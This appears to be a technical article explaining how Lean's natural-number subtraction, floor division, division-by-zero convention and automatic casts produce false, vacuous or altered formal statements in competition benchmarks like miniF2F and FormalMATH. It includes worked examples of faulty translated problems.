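# Natural-number subtraction, floor division, division by zero and casts in formalized competition problems

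## What Lean checks, and how its arithmetic differs from school arithmetic

Lean is a programming language in which people can write mathematics precisely enough for a computer to check it. Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes it as both a theorem prover and a general-purpose programming language, with a large mathematical library called Mathlib. AI researchers test provers, which are AI systems that write Lean proofs, by translating mathematics competition problems into Lean and counting how many a prover solves. Lean checks the proofs, but a person still has to check the translations, and arithmetic is one source of errors in them. In Lean, 2 - 3 can equal 0, 1/4 can equal 0, and 1/0 always equals 0. A translation that looks right can therefore be false, trivially true, or harder than the original problem.

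### Statements, proofs and the kernel

A competition problem as people write it is the informal problem. The theorem that a translator writes in Lean to stand for it is the formal statement. One short informal problem defines an operation on positive integers by a * b = a^b + b^a and asks for a proof that 2 * 6 = 100. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, print its formal statement, which looks like this in current Lean with friendlier names:

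```
theorem mathd_algebra_15
    (star : ℕ → ℕ → ℕ)
    (h : ∀ a b, 0 < a ∧ 0 < b → star a b = a ^ b + b ^ a) :
    star 2 6 = 100 := by
  sorry
```

The second line introduces a function that takes two natural numbers and returns a natural number. The next line is a hypothesis, `h`, that gives the function's value when both inputs are positive. The colon just before the conclusion separates what the prover may assume from what it has to show, and `sorry` stands in for the missing proof. A proof replaces `sorry` with instructions to rewrite `star 2 6` using `h`, compute that 2^6 + 6^2 is 64 + 36, and confirm that 2 and 6 are positive, as `h` requires.

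Lean turns these instructions into a fully explicit proof and passes it to the kernel, the small part of the system that checks whether a proof establishes its formal statement. The informal problem plays no part in this check, which is why Ammanamanchi and colleagues, who audited five Lean benchmarks, call the kernel the trust boundary. The kernel gives mathematical certainty that the proof establishes the formal statement, but people have to establish by other means whether the translation is faithful and whether the source problem was correct. A formal statement whose meaning differs from that of its informal problem is a misformalization, and the kernel accepts any correct proof of it.

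The example comes from miniF2F, a benchmark that Zheng, Han and Polu published in 2022. It has 488 olympiad-level problems, 244 for validation (the set that developers use while building a system) and 244 for the final test. The first release was for Lean 3. Lean 4, whose first stable version appeared in September 2023, has a different syntax, so several groups ported the statements, and some corrected them along the way. Several versions of miniF2F are now in circulation, and according to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, papers often don't specify which one they used. The versions differ even on the small problem above. The one from the company Harmonic omits the operation and states only that 2^6 + 6^2 = 100, and the kernel would certify a proof of either statement.

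### Four types of number and two shared signs

In school arithmetic, 3 is a single object that is a natural number, an integer, a fraction and a real number. Lean has separate types for the natural numbers (ℕ, which starts at 0), the integers (ℤ), the rationals (ℚ) and the reals (ℝ), so the 3 in ℕ and the 3 in ℝ are different objects. A function called a cast maps the first to the second, and Lean often inserts it automatically.

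The signs - and / work on all four types, but they stand for a different function on each, and the results differ:

| Expression | On ℕ | On ℤ | On ℚ or ℝ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 - 3 | 0 | -1 | -1 |
| 7 / 2 | 3 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 1 / 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| (-7) / 2 | (no -7 in ℕ) | -4 | -3.5 |
| 1 / 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a thread in the Zulip Chat Archive (2024), the record of the Lean community's forum, the mathematician Michael Stoll pointed out that division on ℕ and division on ℚ share a sign but are not compatible with the usual cast from ℕ to ℚ. Dividing 7 by 2 in ℕ and then casting the result to ℚ gives 3, while casting both numbers first and then dividing gives 3.5. In the same thread, Riccardo Brasca advised beginners to avoid subtraction and division on ℕ. Translators use ℕ anyway because so many competition problems involve positive integers.

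### Subtraction and division on ℕ

Lean builds ℕ from zero and a successor function, so that 1 is `succ 0`, 2 is `succ 1`, and so on. The predecessor function `pred` takes one successor off again. At 0 there is nothing to take off, and `pred 0` is 0. Subtraction is repeated predecessor, and two equations in Lean's *Init.Data.Nat.Basic* settle it completely:

```
n - 0      = n
n - succ m = pred (n - m)
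```

*Pursuit of Truth and Beauty in Lean 4* (Dvořák, 2026) works through 7 - 2 and 1 - 3. The first unfolds to `pred (pred 7)`, which is 5. The second unfolds to `pred (pred (pred 1))`, where the innermost `pred` gives 0 and the other two leave it at 0. In this truncated subtraction, a - b is 0 whenever b is at least a. The Lean Language Reference's *Natural Numbers* chapter lists 8 - 20 = 0 as an example, and an older manual page, Lean's *Natural numbers*, gives 5 - 10 = 0 as a theorem with a one-word proof.

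Truncation loses information, so the familiar law a - b + b = a can fail. For example, 2 - 3 is 0, so 2 - 3 + 3 is 3 rather than 2. The law holds when b ≤ a. A hypothesis that rules out the bad case, such as b ≤ a, is a guard.

Division on ℕ counts how many times the divisor fits into the dividend. LeanSearch's *Init.Data.Nat.Div.Basic*, a searchable copy of the library's source code, includes the recursive rule:

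```
x / y = (x - y) / y + 1    if 0 < y and y ≤ x
x / y = 0                  otherwise
```

So 8 / 3 is 5 / 3 + 1, which is 2 / 3 + 1 + 1, and since 3 does not fit into 2, the answer is 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. (The rule uses truncated subtraction, but the condition y ≤ x ensures that nothing is truncated.) For 1 / 4, the condition y ≤ x fails and the result is 0. For 5 / 0, the condition 0 < y fails and the result is also 0. Division on ℕ can therefore give 0 because the divisor is larger than the dividend or because the divisor is 0, and we cannot tell which from the result alone.

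The first reason is floor division, which discards the remainder. It is a legitimate operation, but most problems intend a different one. The second is division by zero, which produces a junk value, the value a Lean function returns where ordinary mathematics leaves the result undefined. Moving to ℚ or ℝ fixes only the first. Division there is exact, so 1 / 4 is a quarter. But Mathlib sets 0⁻¹ = 0, which makes a / 0 = 0 on those types as well.

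### Rounding negative integers

Subtraction on ℤ is ordinary subtraction. Division on ℤ still discards the remainder, and its definition must specify which way to round when negative numbers are involved.

According to Lean's documentation page for integer division, *Init.Data.Int.DivMod.Basic*, x / y rounds down when y is positive and up when y is negative, and x / 0 is 0. For any non-zero divisor, this rounding keeps the remainder non-negative and smaller than the divisor's absolute value. For example, (-12) / 7 is -2 with remainder 2, and (-12) / (-7) is 2, also with remainder 2.

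For (-7) / 2 the exact quotient is -3.5, which Lean rounds down to -4, leaving remainder 1. Ammanamanchi and colleagues, describing one of their automated checkers, wrongly write that integer division truncates toward zero, which would give -3 with remainder -1. That rule belongs to a separate function, `Int.tdiv`, although `/` also followed it in early versions of Lean. The two rules agree whenever the dividend is zero or positive, so the error is harmless for most competition problems, but a reader who applies the paper's rule to a negative dividend can get the wrong value. Brackets matter for the same reason, since -(7 / 2) is -3.

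### Why Lean defines 1/0 at all

Newcomers tend to find this alarming. In December 2025, Boldt asked the Lean forum, in *Division by zero; integrating non-integrable functions*, whether somebody might divide by zero deep inside a complicated proof without Lean reporting an error. Many joke proofs that 1 = 0 rely on a hidden division by zero.

The convention is needed because subtraction on ℕ takes two natural numbers and must return a natural number, even for 0 - 1, as one reply in the Zulip Chat Archive (2024) explains. Xiyu Zhai argued in another thread of the Zulip Chat Archive (2024) that the difference of two natural numbers should be an integer, which is how most people think of it. Lean's designers could have chosen that type, but then n - 1 could no longer serve directly as, say, the index of a sequence.

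Other designs exist. In the older Lean 3 library, mathlib's *Partial predecessor and partial subtraction on the natural numbers* documents a subtraction that returns an option type, which holds either a number or nothing. Jason Rute noted in the Zulip Chat Archive (2020) that one then has to keep unwrapping results to calculate with them. A stricter design requires a proof that the denominator is not zero before each division. According to *Adventures in Formalization 4* (Mulligan, 2015), the proof assistant Agda does this, though it first tries to find the proof itself. Jireh Loreaux, replying to Boldt, suggested trying the strict approach on 1 / ((2 / 3) + (4 / 5)) with a Mathlib operation that accepts only invertible divisors. Each of the three divisions in this expression needs evidence about its divisor, including that 2/3 + 4/5 is not zero.

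With junk values, writing a / b creates no proof obligation, and many lemmas need fewer hypotheses. Kevin Buzzard's standard example, in the Zulip Chat Archive (2023), is (a + b) / c = a / c + b / c. On ℚ or ℝ it holds for every c, because both sides are 0 when c = 0. (On ℕ it can fail because division rounds down. With a = b = 1 and c = 2, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0 + 0.) Some laws of division on ℕ also hold without assuming the divisor is nonzero. Multiplying the quotient by the divisor and adding the remainder gives back the dividend even when the divisor is 0, since Lean defines the remainder of m on division by 0 to be m. The lemma (a / b) * (c / d) ≤ (a * c) / (b * d) also needs no condition on b or d, and its proof in LeanSearch handles each zero case in one line.

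These conventions don't let anyone prove 1 = 0, because the theorems that need the missing conditions include them as hypotheses. For example, the library theorem in LeanSearch that derives x < k from x / k = 0 also requires a proof of 0 < k. Without that condition the theorem would be false, since 5 / 0 = 0 but 5 is not less than 0. The joke proofs fail at a similar step, where a cancellation requires a non-zero factor and the factor is zero. A contributor to *Division and Mod by 0*, a Rocq Discourse thread about a related proof assistant with the same convention, argues that a proof using this convention verifies more than a conventional one because it also covers the zero case.

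That settles Boldt's worry about proofs but not his worry about meaning, which the people who answered him conceded. Bhavik Mehta said that Lean will never accept an incorrect proof, but it may accept a correct proof of a dubious statement. James Hanson gave the example of the Riemann zeta function, which has no value at 1 in ordinary mathematics. In Mathlib, its value there is ½(γ − log 4π), where γ is Euler's constant, as a by-product of 1/0 = 0. Mathlib's contributors had to prove that this number is not zero. If it were, some innocent-looking formal versions of the Riemann hypothesis would be false for a reason unrelated to number theory. Mathlib's own version includes the condition s ≠ 1 anyway.

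Library theorems get this sort of attention because other people build on them and soon run into trouble if a theorem behaves badly at zero. Benchmark problems have no such users, and Lean compiles the file whether or not the translator includes a guard.

### Five effects on a translated problem

When Lean's arithmetic differs from the intended arithmetic, the effect on the formal statement ranges from no harm to making it useless. The short examples below are invented, and all their variables are in ℕ.

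Lean's arithmetic often leaves a statement's meaning unchanged. Given the hypothesis 1 ≤ n, the equation (n - 1) + 1 = n holds in Lean as it does in school arithmetic, because the subtraction never truncates. Without that hypothesis the statement is false, since at n = 0 the left side is 1. No prover can prove a false statement, so every attempt at the problem counts as a failure.

Floor division can also make a hypothesis false. Suppose a problem gives a quarter of x as 3 and asks for x, and the translator writes the hypothesis 1 / 4 * x = 3 and the conclusion x = 12. On ℕ, 1 / 4 is 0, so the hypothesis amounts to 0 = 3, from which x = 13 follows as well as x = 12. A statement with contradictory hypotheses is called vacuous, and a prover can prove it without doing any of the problem's mathematics. If the faulty expression is in the conclusion instead, with x = 12 as the hypothesis, the statement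 is false.

A weakened statement is true but easier to prove than the informal problem. For example, the inequality a² + b² − 2ab ≥ 0 is a standard early exercise in recognising the left side as (a − b)². Over ℕ, it holds because every natural number is at least 0, so the proof doesn't require that step.

Finally, a statement can remain true on ℕ but become harder to prove. On ℤ, (a - b) * c = a * c - b * c takes one step of algebra. On ℕ, a proof from the definitions has to treat the case a < b separately, where both sides are 0. A competition problem with several subtractions can have many such cases, which the informal solution does not address.

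Ammanamanchi and colleagues classify faults differently, by whether the translator omitted something or encoded it wrongly, and they write that omissions typically make a problem easier. That is right when the translator drops part of the conclusion, but omitting a guard such as b ≤ a or b ≠ 0 can make the problem harder, not easier. The theorem then has to hold in additional cases, which are exactly the ones where Lean's arithmetic differs from ordinary arithmetic. An added case may be trivially true, as with (a + b) / c at c = 0 on the rationals, or it may need its own argument, or it may be false. The only way to tell is to work out the values.

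False and harder statements also lower a prover's score, while vacuous and weakened ones raise it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues point out that these effects can partly cancel within a single benchmark, so a believable overall score is no evidence that the individual statements are sound.

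## Working out the type of every operation

To find the value of a - b or a / b in a formal statement, a reader first needs to know the type in which Lean carries out the operation, and the text often doesn't show it. For example, a translator can write `x + n` with x real and n natural, and Lean supplies the missing cast, which LeanSearch's *Init.Coe* calls a coercion. Casting before a subtraction can give a different answer from casting after it, and both versions compile. *FORMALRX* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study that sorts translation errors into 28 categories, points out that Lean's tools for converting between types during a proof can't repair a statement that is already wrong.

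### How Lean places the casts

Elaboration is the step in which Lean works out the type of every part of an expression and inserts the casts. Lean 4 elaborates a whole arithmetic expression at once. In *Glitch?*, Jones (2024) asked the Lean forum why (-1/2) * 2 came out as -2. Kyle Miller, a Lean developer, explained the procedure in the discussion, using the example `x + (y + 2) * f z`.

Lean first collects the parts that the arithmetic signs join, looking inside any brackets. Miller calls these parts leaves, and here they are x, y, 2 and f z. Lean works out the type of each leaf without looking at the rest of the expression. It then compares the types in pairs, along with any type that the surrounding text requires, and keeps the wider one, to which it can cast the other. Lean then puts a cast on each leaf whose type is narrower than the widest.

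Suppose x is real, y is a natural number and f z is an integer. Lean can cast ℕ to ℤ and ℤ to ℝ, so the widest type is ℝ and the result is `x + (↑y + 2) * ↑(f z)`, where the arrow ↑ marks a cast. The 2 has no arrow because a numeral has no fixed type, so Lean can read it directly as a real number.

In an equation or inequality, Lean compares the types of the leaves on both sides together, according to *Auxiliary elaboration functions*, Lean's documentation for this procedure. If z is an integer and a and b are natural numbers, then `z = a - b` becomes `z = ↑a - ↑b`, with the subtraction in ℤ. When Lean has no cast in either direction between two of the types, as with matrices of different shapes, it skips inserting casts altogether.

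### Casting before or after the operation

Take a = 2, b = 5, m = 7 and n = 2, all in ℕ:

| Text in the statement | After elaboration | Value |
|---|---|---|
| `(a - b : ℤ)` | `↑a - ↑b` | -3 |
| `((a - b : ℕ) : ℤ)` | `↑(a - b)` | 0 |
| `(m / n : ℝ)` | `↑m / ↑n` | 3.5 |
| `((m / n : ℕ) : ℝ)` | `↑(m / n)` | 3 |

The notation `(e : T)` is a type ascription. In the first row, it adds ℤ to the types Lean compares. Because ℤ is wider than ℕ, Lean casts `a` and `b` to ℤ before subtracting. In the second row, the inner ascription makes Lean subtract in ℕ, where truncation gives 0, before casting the result to ℤ. The division rows work the same way.

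People who have used other programming languages often expect the second reading. Duchon (2024), in *Coercions from Nat to Int*, computed (3 - 4) + 2, with 3 and 4 declared as natural numbers and 2 as an integer. He expected 2, with 3 - 4 becoming 0, but Lean returned 1. The brackets made no difference because Lean ignores them when choosing the type of the subtraction. When he replaced the minus sign with the named function `Nat.sub`, he got 2, since a call to a named function is a leaf. An explicit arrow has the same effect. In *Regression in coercion inference* (Carneiro, 2022), Lean's creator Leonardo de Moura showed that when `a` is an integer, `a = ↑(b - c)` subtracts in ℕ, whereas `a = b - c` subtracts in ℤ.

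### Numerals with nothing to fix their type

A numeral takes its type from its surroundings. If they don't supply one, Lean uses ℕ, so `10 - 12` on its own is 0. If the expression contains a negative sign, as in `-1/2`, Lean uses ℤ instead, because ℕ has no negation.

A September 2025 question in the Zulip Chat Archive shows both readings in one short proof. The user wanted to show that some negative real number has a square below 1 and offered -1/2. The proof required a real number there, so Lean treated -1/2 as minus a half. A later line stated that (-1/2)^2 = 1/4 without indicating that the numbers were real, so Lean interpreted it in ℤ. In ℤ, -1/2 rounds down to -1 and 1/4 is 0, so the line meant 1 = 0. Jones's -2 arose in the same way, as -1 times 2.

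Such an error in a proof usually shows up because the proof stops working, but a benchmark statement can contain one without anything failing. A reader should therefore look for any part of a statement that consists only of numerals and check whether the same calculation includes something of known type.

### Where the casts stop

The calculation covers +, -, *, / and a few similar operators. Everything else is a leaf, and Lean can put a cast on a leaf but not inside it.

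An exponent does not affect the type of the expression around it. In `2 ^ n + y`, with n natural and y real, Lean makes the 2 real and leaves n natural, which is normally what the translator intended. Fractional exponents are less safe, because in `x ^ (1/4)`, with x real, nothing sets the type of the numerals in the exponent. Lean defaults to ℕ, where 1/4 is 0, so the whole expression is 1. The exponent 1/4 in miniF2F's mathd_algebra_275 is an example.

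A function determines the type of its argument. Lean's older manual page on natural numbers, part of the Lean Language Reference, defines a function f on the integers by f(x) = x - 1 and evaluates `f (3 - 5)`. The result is -3 because f takes an integer, so 3 - 5 is -2. If u is a sequence of real numbers indexed by ℕ, the subtraction in `u (n - 1)` takes place in ℕ, even in an equation between real numbers. At n = 0 the expression is u(0), because 0 - 1 is 0 in ℕ.

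A sum written with ∑ is also a leaf, and this is harder to spot. Compare two ways of saying that the sum of k - 1 for k = 0, 1, 2 is zero:

```
(∑ k ∈ Finset.range 3, (k - 1)) = (0 : ℤ)
(∑ k ∈ Finset.range 3, (k - 1) : ℤ) = 0
```

In the first line, Lean elaborates the sum before it compares types across the equals sign. Because k is a natural number, the three terms are 0, 0 and 1, and Lean casts only their total, 1, to ℤ, which makes the line false. In the second line, the ascription applies to the sum itself, so Lean passes ℤ down to the terms. They become -1, 0 and 1, which makes the line true.

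The terms of a sum can still give the whole sum a wider type, such as ℤ instead of ℕ. Van Doorn (2024) reported in *elaboration issue involving powers and sums* that Lean rejected an equation between a natural number x and a sum of terms y * x ^ 2, where y is an integer. Since Miller's fix, Lean accepts the equation and casts both occurrences of x to ℤ.

Experts also get these types wrong. *Bugs in the book "Mathematics in Lean"* (Manthe, 2023) reports that a proof skeleton in that textbook contained the term (1 / 2) ^ i, in which 1 / 2 was a natural number and therefore equal to 0. The error had been corrected in the solutions but not in the exercises.

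A variable defined with `let` gets its type at the definition. With a = 2 and b = 5 in ℕ, `let d := a - b` makes d the natural number 0, and casting d to ℤ later still gives 0. Writing `let d : ℤ := a - b` makes d the integer -3.

### From ℤ back to ℕ, and the wrong type from the start

Automatic casts go from narrower number types to wider ones, from ℕ towards ℝ. To go from ℤ to ℕ, a translator has to write a function such as `Int.toNat`, which keeps non-negative integers unchanged and sends negative ones to 0. This can undo the benefit of subtracting in ℤ. For example, `(2 - 5 : ℤ).toNat` is 0, the same result as truncated subtraction. Similarly, a hypothesis `x.toNat = 0` holds for every x ≤ 0, not only for x = 0. The guard 0 ≤ x ensures that `Int.toNat` preserves the value of x, and one of the checkers that Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote reports each use of the function for which it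 cannot prove that guard.

A translator can also avoid casts by declaring a variable as natural where the problem says integer or real. This changes which numbers the statement covers, even if every operation gives the expected result. "If x² = 4 then x = 2" is true on ℕ but false on ℤ, where x can be -2. If a problem assumes a real number x with 2x = 7, declaring x as natural leaves the hypothesis `2 * x = 7` with no solution, so the statement is vacuously true. If the problem instead asks for a proof that such an x exists, the same declaration makes the statement false. When a problem says "positive integer" and the translator uses ℕ, the hypothesis 0 < n has to be added because ℕ includes 0.

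Declaring everything real isn't a safe default either. It allows fractions where the problem calls for whole numbers, and, as Ammanamanchi and colleagues note, it loses decidable equality, which lets Lean check an equation between two natural numbers by computing both sides. The type should match the problem, and casts should come before any subtraction or division that is meant as ordinary arithmetic.

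### Lean 3, Lean 4 and the port of miniF2F

The original miniF2F statements were in Lean 3, which placed casts from the outside in, passing the required type down to the parts. Lean 4 uses a different method, but the two often agree. For example, Bailey (2021), in *Casting*, ascribed a real type to 2 * n / 3 in Lean 3, with n = 1 in ℕ, hoping to get the natural-number answer 0 as a real number. Lean 3 cast the parts before doing the arithmetic and produced two thirds, as Lean 4 would.

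Some of the other differences between Lean 3 and Lean 4 are harmless. If n is a natural number and z is an integer, Lean 4 accepts both `z + n` and `n + z`, while Lean 3 accepted only `z + n`. A translator using Lean 3 would have seen the error on `n + z` and written the cast by hand.

An equation can change meaning between Lean 3 and Lean 4 without causing an error. Kevin Buzzard remarked in Manthe's thread that Lean 4, unlike Lean 3, tries to work out the types of the two sides of an equation independently. Buzzard (2022), in *elaboration of coercions*, had already found that a common Lean 3 way to write equations about inverses behaved differently in Lean 4. By the same reasoning, `(0 : ℤ) = ∑ k ∈ Finset.range 3, (k - 1)`, written in each version's syntax, is true in Lean 3, which passes ℤ into the sum, and false in Lean 4, which doesn't.

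Lean 4 itself has also changed. In *elab goals for concrete arith*, Selsam (2021) described trying to formalize olympiad problems in an early version and finding the elaboration of arithmetic by far the biggest difficulty. Exponents caused trouble for longer. In *syntax for powers?*, Loeffler (2023) reported in June that Lean 3 had read the 2 in x ^ 2 as a natural number, whereas Lean 4 read it as real whenever x was. In the same thread, Oliver Nash gave an example that one automated tactic could prove only if the file did not import Mathlib's theory of real powers. In *addressing lean4#2220 (HPow elaboration)*, Miller (2023) proposed that only the base should count in choosing the common type, and Lean adopted the change late that year. Miller (2023) announced it in *RFC for fixing lean4#2220*, calling it technically a breaking change.

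For x ^ 2 the change affects the proof but not the value, since the two kinds of power agree. For x ^ (1/4) with x real, it can change the value. Under the earlier rule the base made the exponent real, so 1/4 was a quarter, but under the current rule 1/4 is 0. A line that is a faithful translation in one version of Lean 4 can therefore be a misformalization in a later one.

It is harder to establish whether any of this altered a miniF2F statement. The Lean 4 version of miniF2F on which Google DeepMind evaluated its prover AlphaProof came from the Lean 3 original through mathport, an automatic translation tool. That version's description says that the maintainers removed all known false statements and strengthened many others, but it doesn't attribute any defect to a cast that moved. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list the move from Lean 3 to Lean 4 among the causes of changed meaning, but their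 worked example is a definition from topology in another benchmark. So the mechanism exists, but neither source identifies a miniF2F statement that changed in this way. Explicit types also protected some of the original statements. For example, the Lean 3 text of the problem about 2 * 6 = 100 wrote its exponents as `(b:ℕ)` and `(a:ℕ)`, which fixes their type in any version.

### Making the types visible

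Buzzard said in Jones's thread that he could no longer predict how Lean 4 would interpret an expression, and that he just writes the code and inspects the result. A reader of a benchmark can inspect its statements in the same way.

The quickest check is to hover over a sign or numeral in an editor such as VS Code, which displays its type. In *Real^Nat should not be interpreted as Real^Real*, Chen (2023) used this to show that Lean was treating the exponent in a square as a real number. The command `#check` with a theorem's name prints the elaborated statement, including the arrows that mark casts. The subtraction is in the wider type in `↑a - ↑b` and in the narrower type in `↑(a - b)`.

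Arrows don't reveal the type of a numeral. In *Documenting lean pitfalls* (Voss, 2025), Sabbir Rahman gave a proof in which a hypothesis and the goal both appeared as y ^ 3 = 10, yet Lean did not accept the hypothesis as a proof of the goal because one 3 was natural and the other real. `set_option pp.numericTypes true` prints numerals with their types. `set_option pp.all true` prints every hidden function and type, which makes even a short statement long.

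A translator can prevent the ambiguity with an ascription. In Jones's thread, Mario Carneiro advised putting it around the whole expression, as in `(1/2 : ℚ)`. Eric Wieser, replying to Bailey, explained that `(x : T)` makes Lean read x as something of type T and insert casts where necessary, which isn't the same as casting x to T. To force a cast after the operation, the translator has to name both types, as in the second and fourth rows of the table above.

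### Why one sign serves incompatible operations

Lean users have asked for separate signs for years. In *integer subtraction / rational division*, Olšák (2020) wanted special symbols for truncated subtraction and integer division so that - and / could keep their usual meanings. The fullest argument came after a beginner, rzeta0 (2024), asked in *why doesn't this fail?* about a proof on ℕ that if a = 4 and b = a/3, then b = 4/3. Lean accepted the proof because a/3 and 4/3 both equal 1 under natural-number division.

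Richard Osborn proposed that dividing two integers should give a rational number unless the user opts into floor division. Riccardo Brasca objected that 6/3 would then be a rational number too, and Michael Stoll added that turning it back into a natural number would take some effort. Brasca said that automation might manage this for particular numbers, but that (2 * n) / n is harder. For subtraction, Lean can't in general tell from a formula whether b ≤ a, so a rule that rejects 3 - 5 on ℕ also has to reject 5 - 3. Brasca defended the present design on the grounds that Mathlib mostly uses a - b where b ≤ a, and mathematicians then expect the answer to be a natural number.

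Wieser accepted that 1/0 = 0 is the best choice within Lean's type system but thought that 1/2 = 0 was a habit inherited from C. Python dropped that habit and now writes floor division as //. Buzzard also wanted different notation. Luigi Massacci pointed out that logicians already have a dotted minus sign for truncated subtraction, though he recalled a worry that programmers would find it odd.

Brasca's argument suits a library better than a benchmark, where a translator may not have noticed that the condition b ≤ a matters. A separate sign would at least show which operation Lean was using, but a reader would still have to check that it was the right one.

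Damiano Testa suggested keeping the notation and adding a beginners' tool that flags natural-number subtraction and division. The checkers from Ammanamanchi and colleagues do something similar for benchmarks. They examine each statement after elaboration, when the type of every operation is explicit, and then look for a guard.

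## Checking subtraction on natural numbers

After establishing that Lean carries out a subtraction a - b in ℕ, the next step is to check whether the hypotheses force b ≤ a. If they don't, the difference can truncate to 0, and the reader has to work out how that affects the rest of the statement. Sometimes it has no effect, but in the two faulty benchmark statements worked through below, it makes the theorem false.

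### Guards in disguise

A statement seldom contains the guard in the form b ≤ a. Wang and colleagues print a formal statement of a 2020 problem from the Putnam, a North American university competition. Its claim, for every natural number k, is essentially this:

```
∑ j ∈ Finset.Icc 0 k, 2 ^ (k - j) * Nat.choose (k + j) j = 4 ^ k
```

`Finset.Icc 0 k` is the set of whole numbers from 0 to k, so j never exceeds k and the subtraction in the exponent gives the same result in ℕ as in the integers. If the sum ran to k + 1, the last exponent would be k - (k + 1), which is 0 in ℕ, and the last power of 2 would be 1 instead of 1/2.

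Wang and colleagues use this statement to show how a small change can go unnoticed. They replace `Finset.Icc 0 k` with `Finset.range k`, which stops at k - 1. The new version compiles but is false, since at k = 1 the left side is 2 and the right side is 4. The subtraction is still safe, so a check for truncation would not catch the error.

A hypothesis about the difference itself can also serve as a guard. Another of their examples assumes 0 < n and `Nat.Prime (2 * n - 1)`. The first hypothesis is enough, because 2n is then at least 2. The second would be enough without it, because a truncated difference is 0 and 0 is not prime. (The statement is broken for an unrelated reason. Its hypothesis that certain numbers are distinct also demands i ≠ j for every pair of indices, including i = j, which makes the statement vacuous.)

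Sometimes the guard is a property of a function. One Mathlib theorem about infinite series has a condition that compares u (n + 2) - u (n + 1) with u (n + 1) - u n, where u is a sequence of natural numbers. The definition of that condition contains no guard, but the theorem has a hypothesis that u is strictly increasing, which serves as one.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues use checkers that try to derive each guard from the hypotheses by simplification and linear arithmetic. They estimate that these checkers prove about 60% of valid guards. Many safe subtractions therefore still produce a warning, and someone has to read the statement to dismiss it.

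### What a truncated difference does in context

In this table, a, b and c are natural numbers, and ∣ means "divides".

| Expression in ℕ | What it amounts to | Same as ordinary subtraction? |
|---|---|---|
| a - b = c, with c > 0 | a = b + c | yes |
| a - b = 0 | a ≤ b | no, ordinarily a = b |
| a - b ≤ c | a ≤ b + c | yes |
| a - b < c, with c > 0 | a < b + c | yes |
| a - b < 0 | never true | no, ordinarily a < b |
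| a - b ≥ c, with c > 0 | a ≥ b + c | yes |
| a - b ≥ 0 | always true | no, ordinarily a ≥ b |
| (a - b) ∣ c, where a < b | c = 0 | no |
| c ∣ (a - b), where a < b | always true | no |

The first row holds because a truncated difference is 0, so any positive difference is the true difference. A hypothesis such as a - b = 3 therefore needs no separate guard. The problem with a - b < c occurs only when c = 0, although Ammanamanchi and colleagues warn that it behaves unexpectedly near zero. The divisibility rows hold because every number divides 0, but 0 divides only itself.

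The effect on difficulty depends on whether the expression is a hypothesis or the conclusion. On natural numbers, a - b = 0 is equivalent to a ≤ b. As a conclusion, it is easier to prove than the intended a = b. As a hypothesis, it makes the theorem cover more cases than the informal problem, and the theorem may be false in some of them. The inequality a - b ≥ 0 is always true, so it is trivial as a conclusion and useless as a hypothesis. A translator who wants to keep the subtraction safe needs the hypothesis `b ≤ a`, not `0 ≤ a - b`.

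These rules apply to a difference that stands alone on its side. Lean reads `a - b + d` from left to right, so it truncates a - b before adding d, and the result is never less than d. As a constructed example, let t be a whole number from 1 to 5 with t² - 10t + 40 = 24. In ordinary arithmetic, t must be 2, since 4 - 20 + 40 = 24. In ℕ, t² is smaller than 10t for all five values, so t² - 10t truncates to 0 and the left side is always 40. A theorem that assumes the equation is therefore vacuous, and a theorem claiming that such a t exists is false.

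Wang and colleagues note that truncation is easy to overlook inside an absolute value. With a = 2 and b = 5, |a - b| should be 3, but if Lean subtracts in ℕ and casts afterwards, the result is 0. Likewise, (a - b)² is 0 instead of 9. People use both forms to avoid working out which number is larger, so a translator has little reason to notice that the order now matters.

### Two false statements from FormalMATH

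FormalMATH is a benchmark of 5,560 Lean 4 statements, ranging from school olympiads to undergraduate mathematics. Problem 5164, which Ammanamanchi and colleagues reproduce, is to determine how two sets are related. M contains a² + 1 for every positive integer a, and N contains b² - 4b + 5 for every positive integer b. Because b² - 4b + 5 equals (b - 2)² + 1, N consists of 1, 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on. M has the same elements except 1, so it is strictly contained in N.

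The formal statement defines M as `{x : ℕ | ∃ a : ℕ, 0 < a ∧ x = a^2 + 1}`, defines N in the same way with `b^2 - 4 * b + 5`, and claims `M ⊂ N`, where ⊂ means strict inclusion. Everything is in ℕ, and nothing ensures that 4b ≤ b², which is false for b = 1, 2 and 3:

| b | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b² - 4b + 5, ordinary | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| b² - 4b + 5, in ℕ | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 17 |

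In Lean, N no longer contains 1 or 2. Since 2 belongs to M, M is not a subset of N, and the theorem is false. Instead, N is a strict subset of M.

The statement olymid_ref_base_3054, which has the form of a FormalMATH name, fails in a different way. The informal problem asks for all positive integers k and n such that 7^k - 3^n divides k⁴ + n², and the answer is k = 2, n = 4. Lightly tidied, the formal statement says this for all natural numbers k and n:

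```
0 < k ∧ 0 < n ∧ 7 ^ k - 3 ^ n ∣ k ^ 4 + n ^ 2 ↔ k = 2 ∧ n = 4
```

At the intended solution, k = 2 and n = 4, the difference is 7² − 3⁴ = 49 − 81 = −32, and k⁴ + n² = 16 + 16 = 32. In the integers, −32 divides 32, but in ℕ the difference is 0, which does not divide 32. The left side of the equivalence is therefore false while the right side is true, so the theorem fails for this pair. The equivalence holds for all other positive k and n because both sides are false. The left side is false either because the informal answer excludes the pair or, when the difference truncates to 0, because 0 does not divide the positive number k⁴ + n².

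The theorem would have been true with only the left-to-right direction. In that constructed version, if the divisibility holds, then k = 2 and n = 4. The prover would still have to handle every case where 7^k is larger than 3^n, but the cases where 7^k is smaller would follow from the rule that 0 divides only 0. The statement would be weakened, and substituting the answer would not reveal the defect.

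Substituting the answer is a quick and effective test of the equivalence as written. Surprisingly, errors of this kind still got past FormalMATH's checks, which were more thorough than most. *FormalMATH* (Yu, Peng et al., 2025) describes a pipeline in which several language models had to agree that each translation was faithful. A prover then tried to prove the negation of each statement, and 12 experts at International Mathematical Olympiad medallist level reviewed what was left. For problem 5164, a proof of the negation needs only the number 2, which is in M but not in Lean's N.

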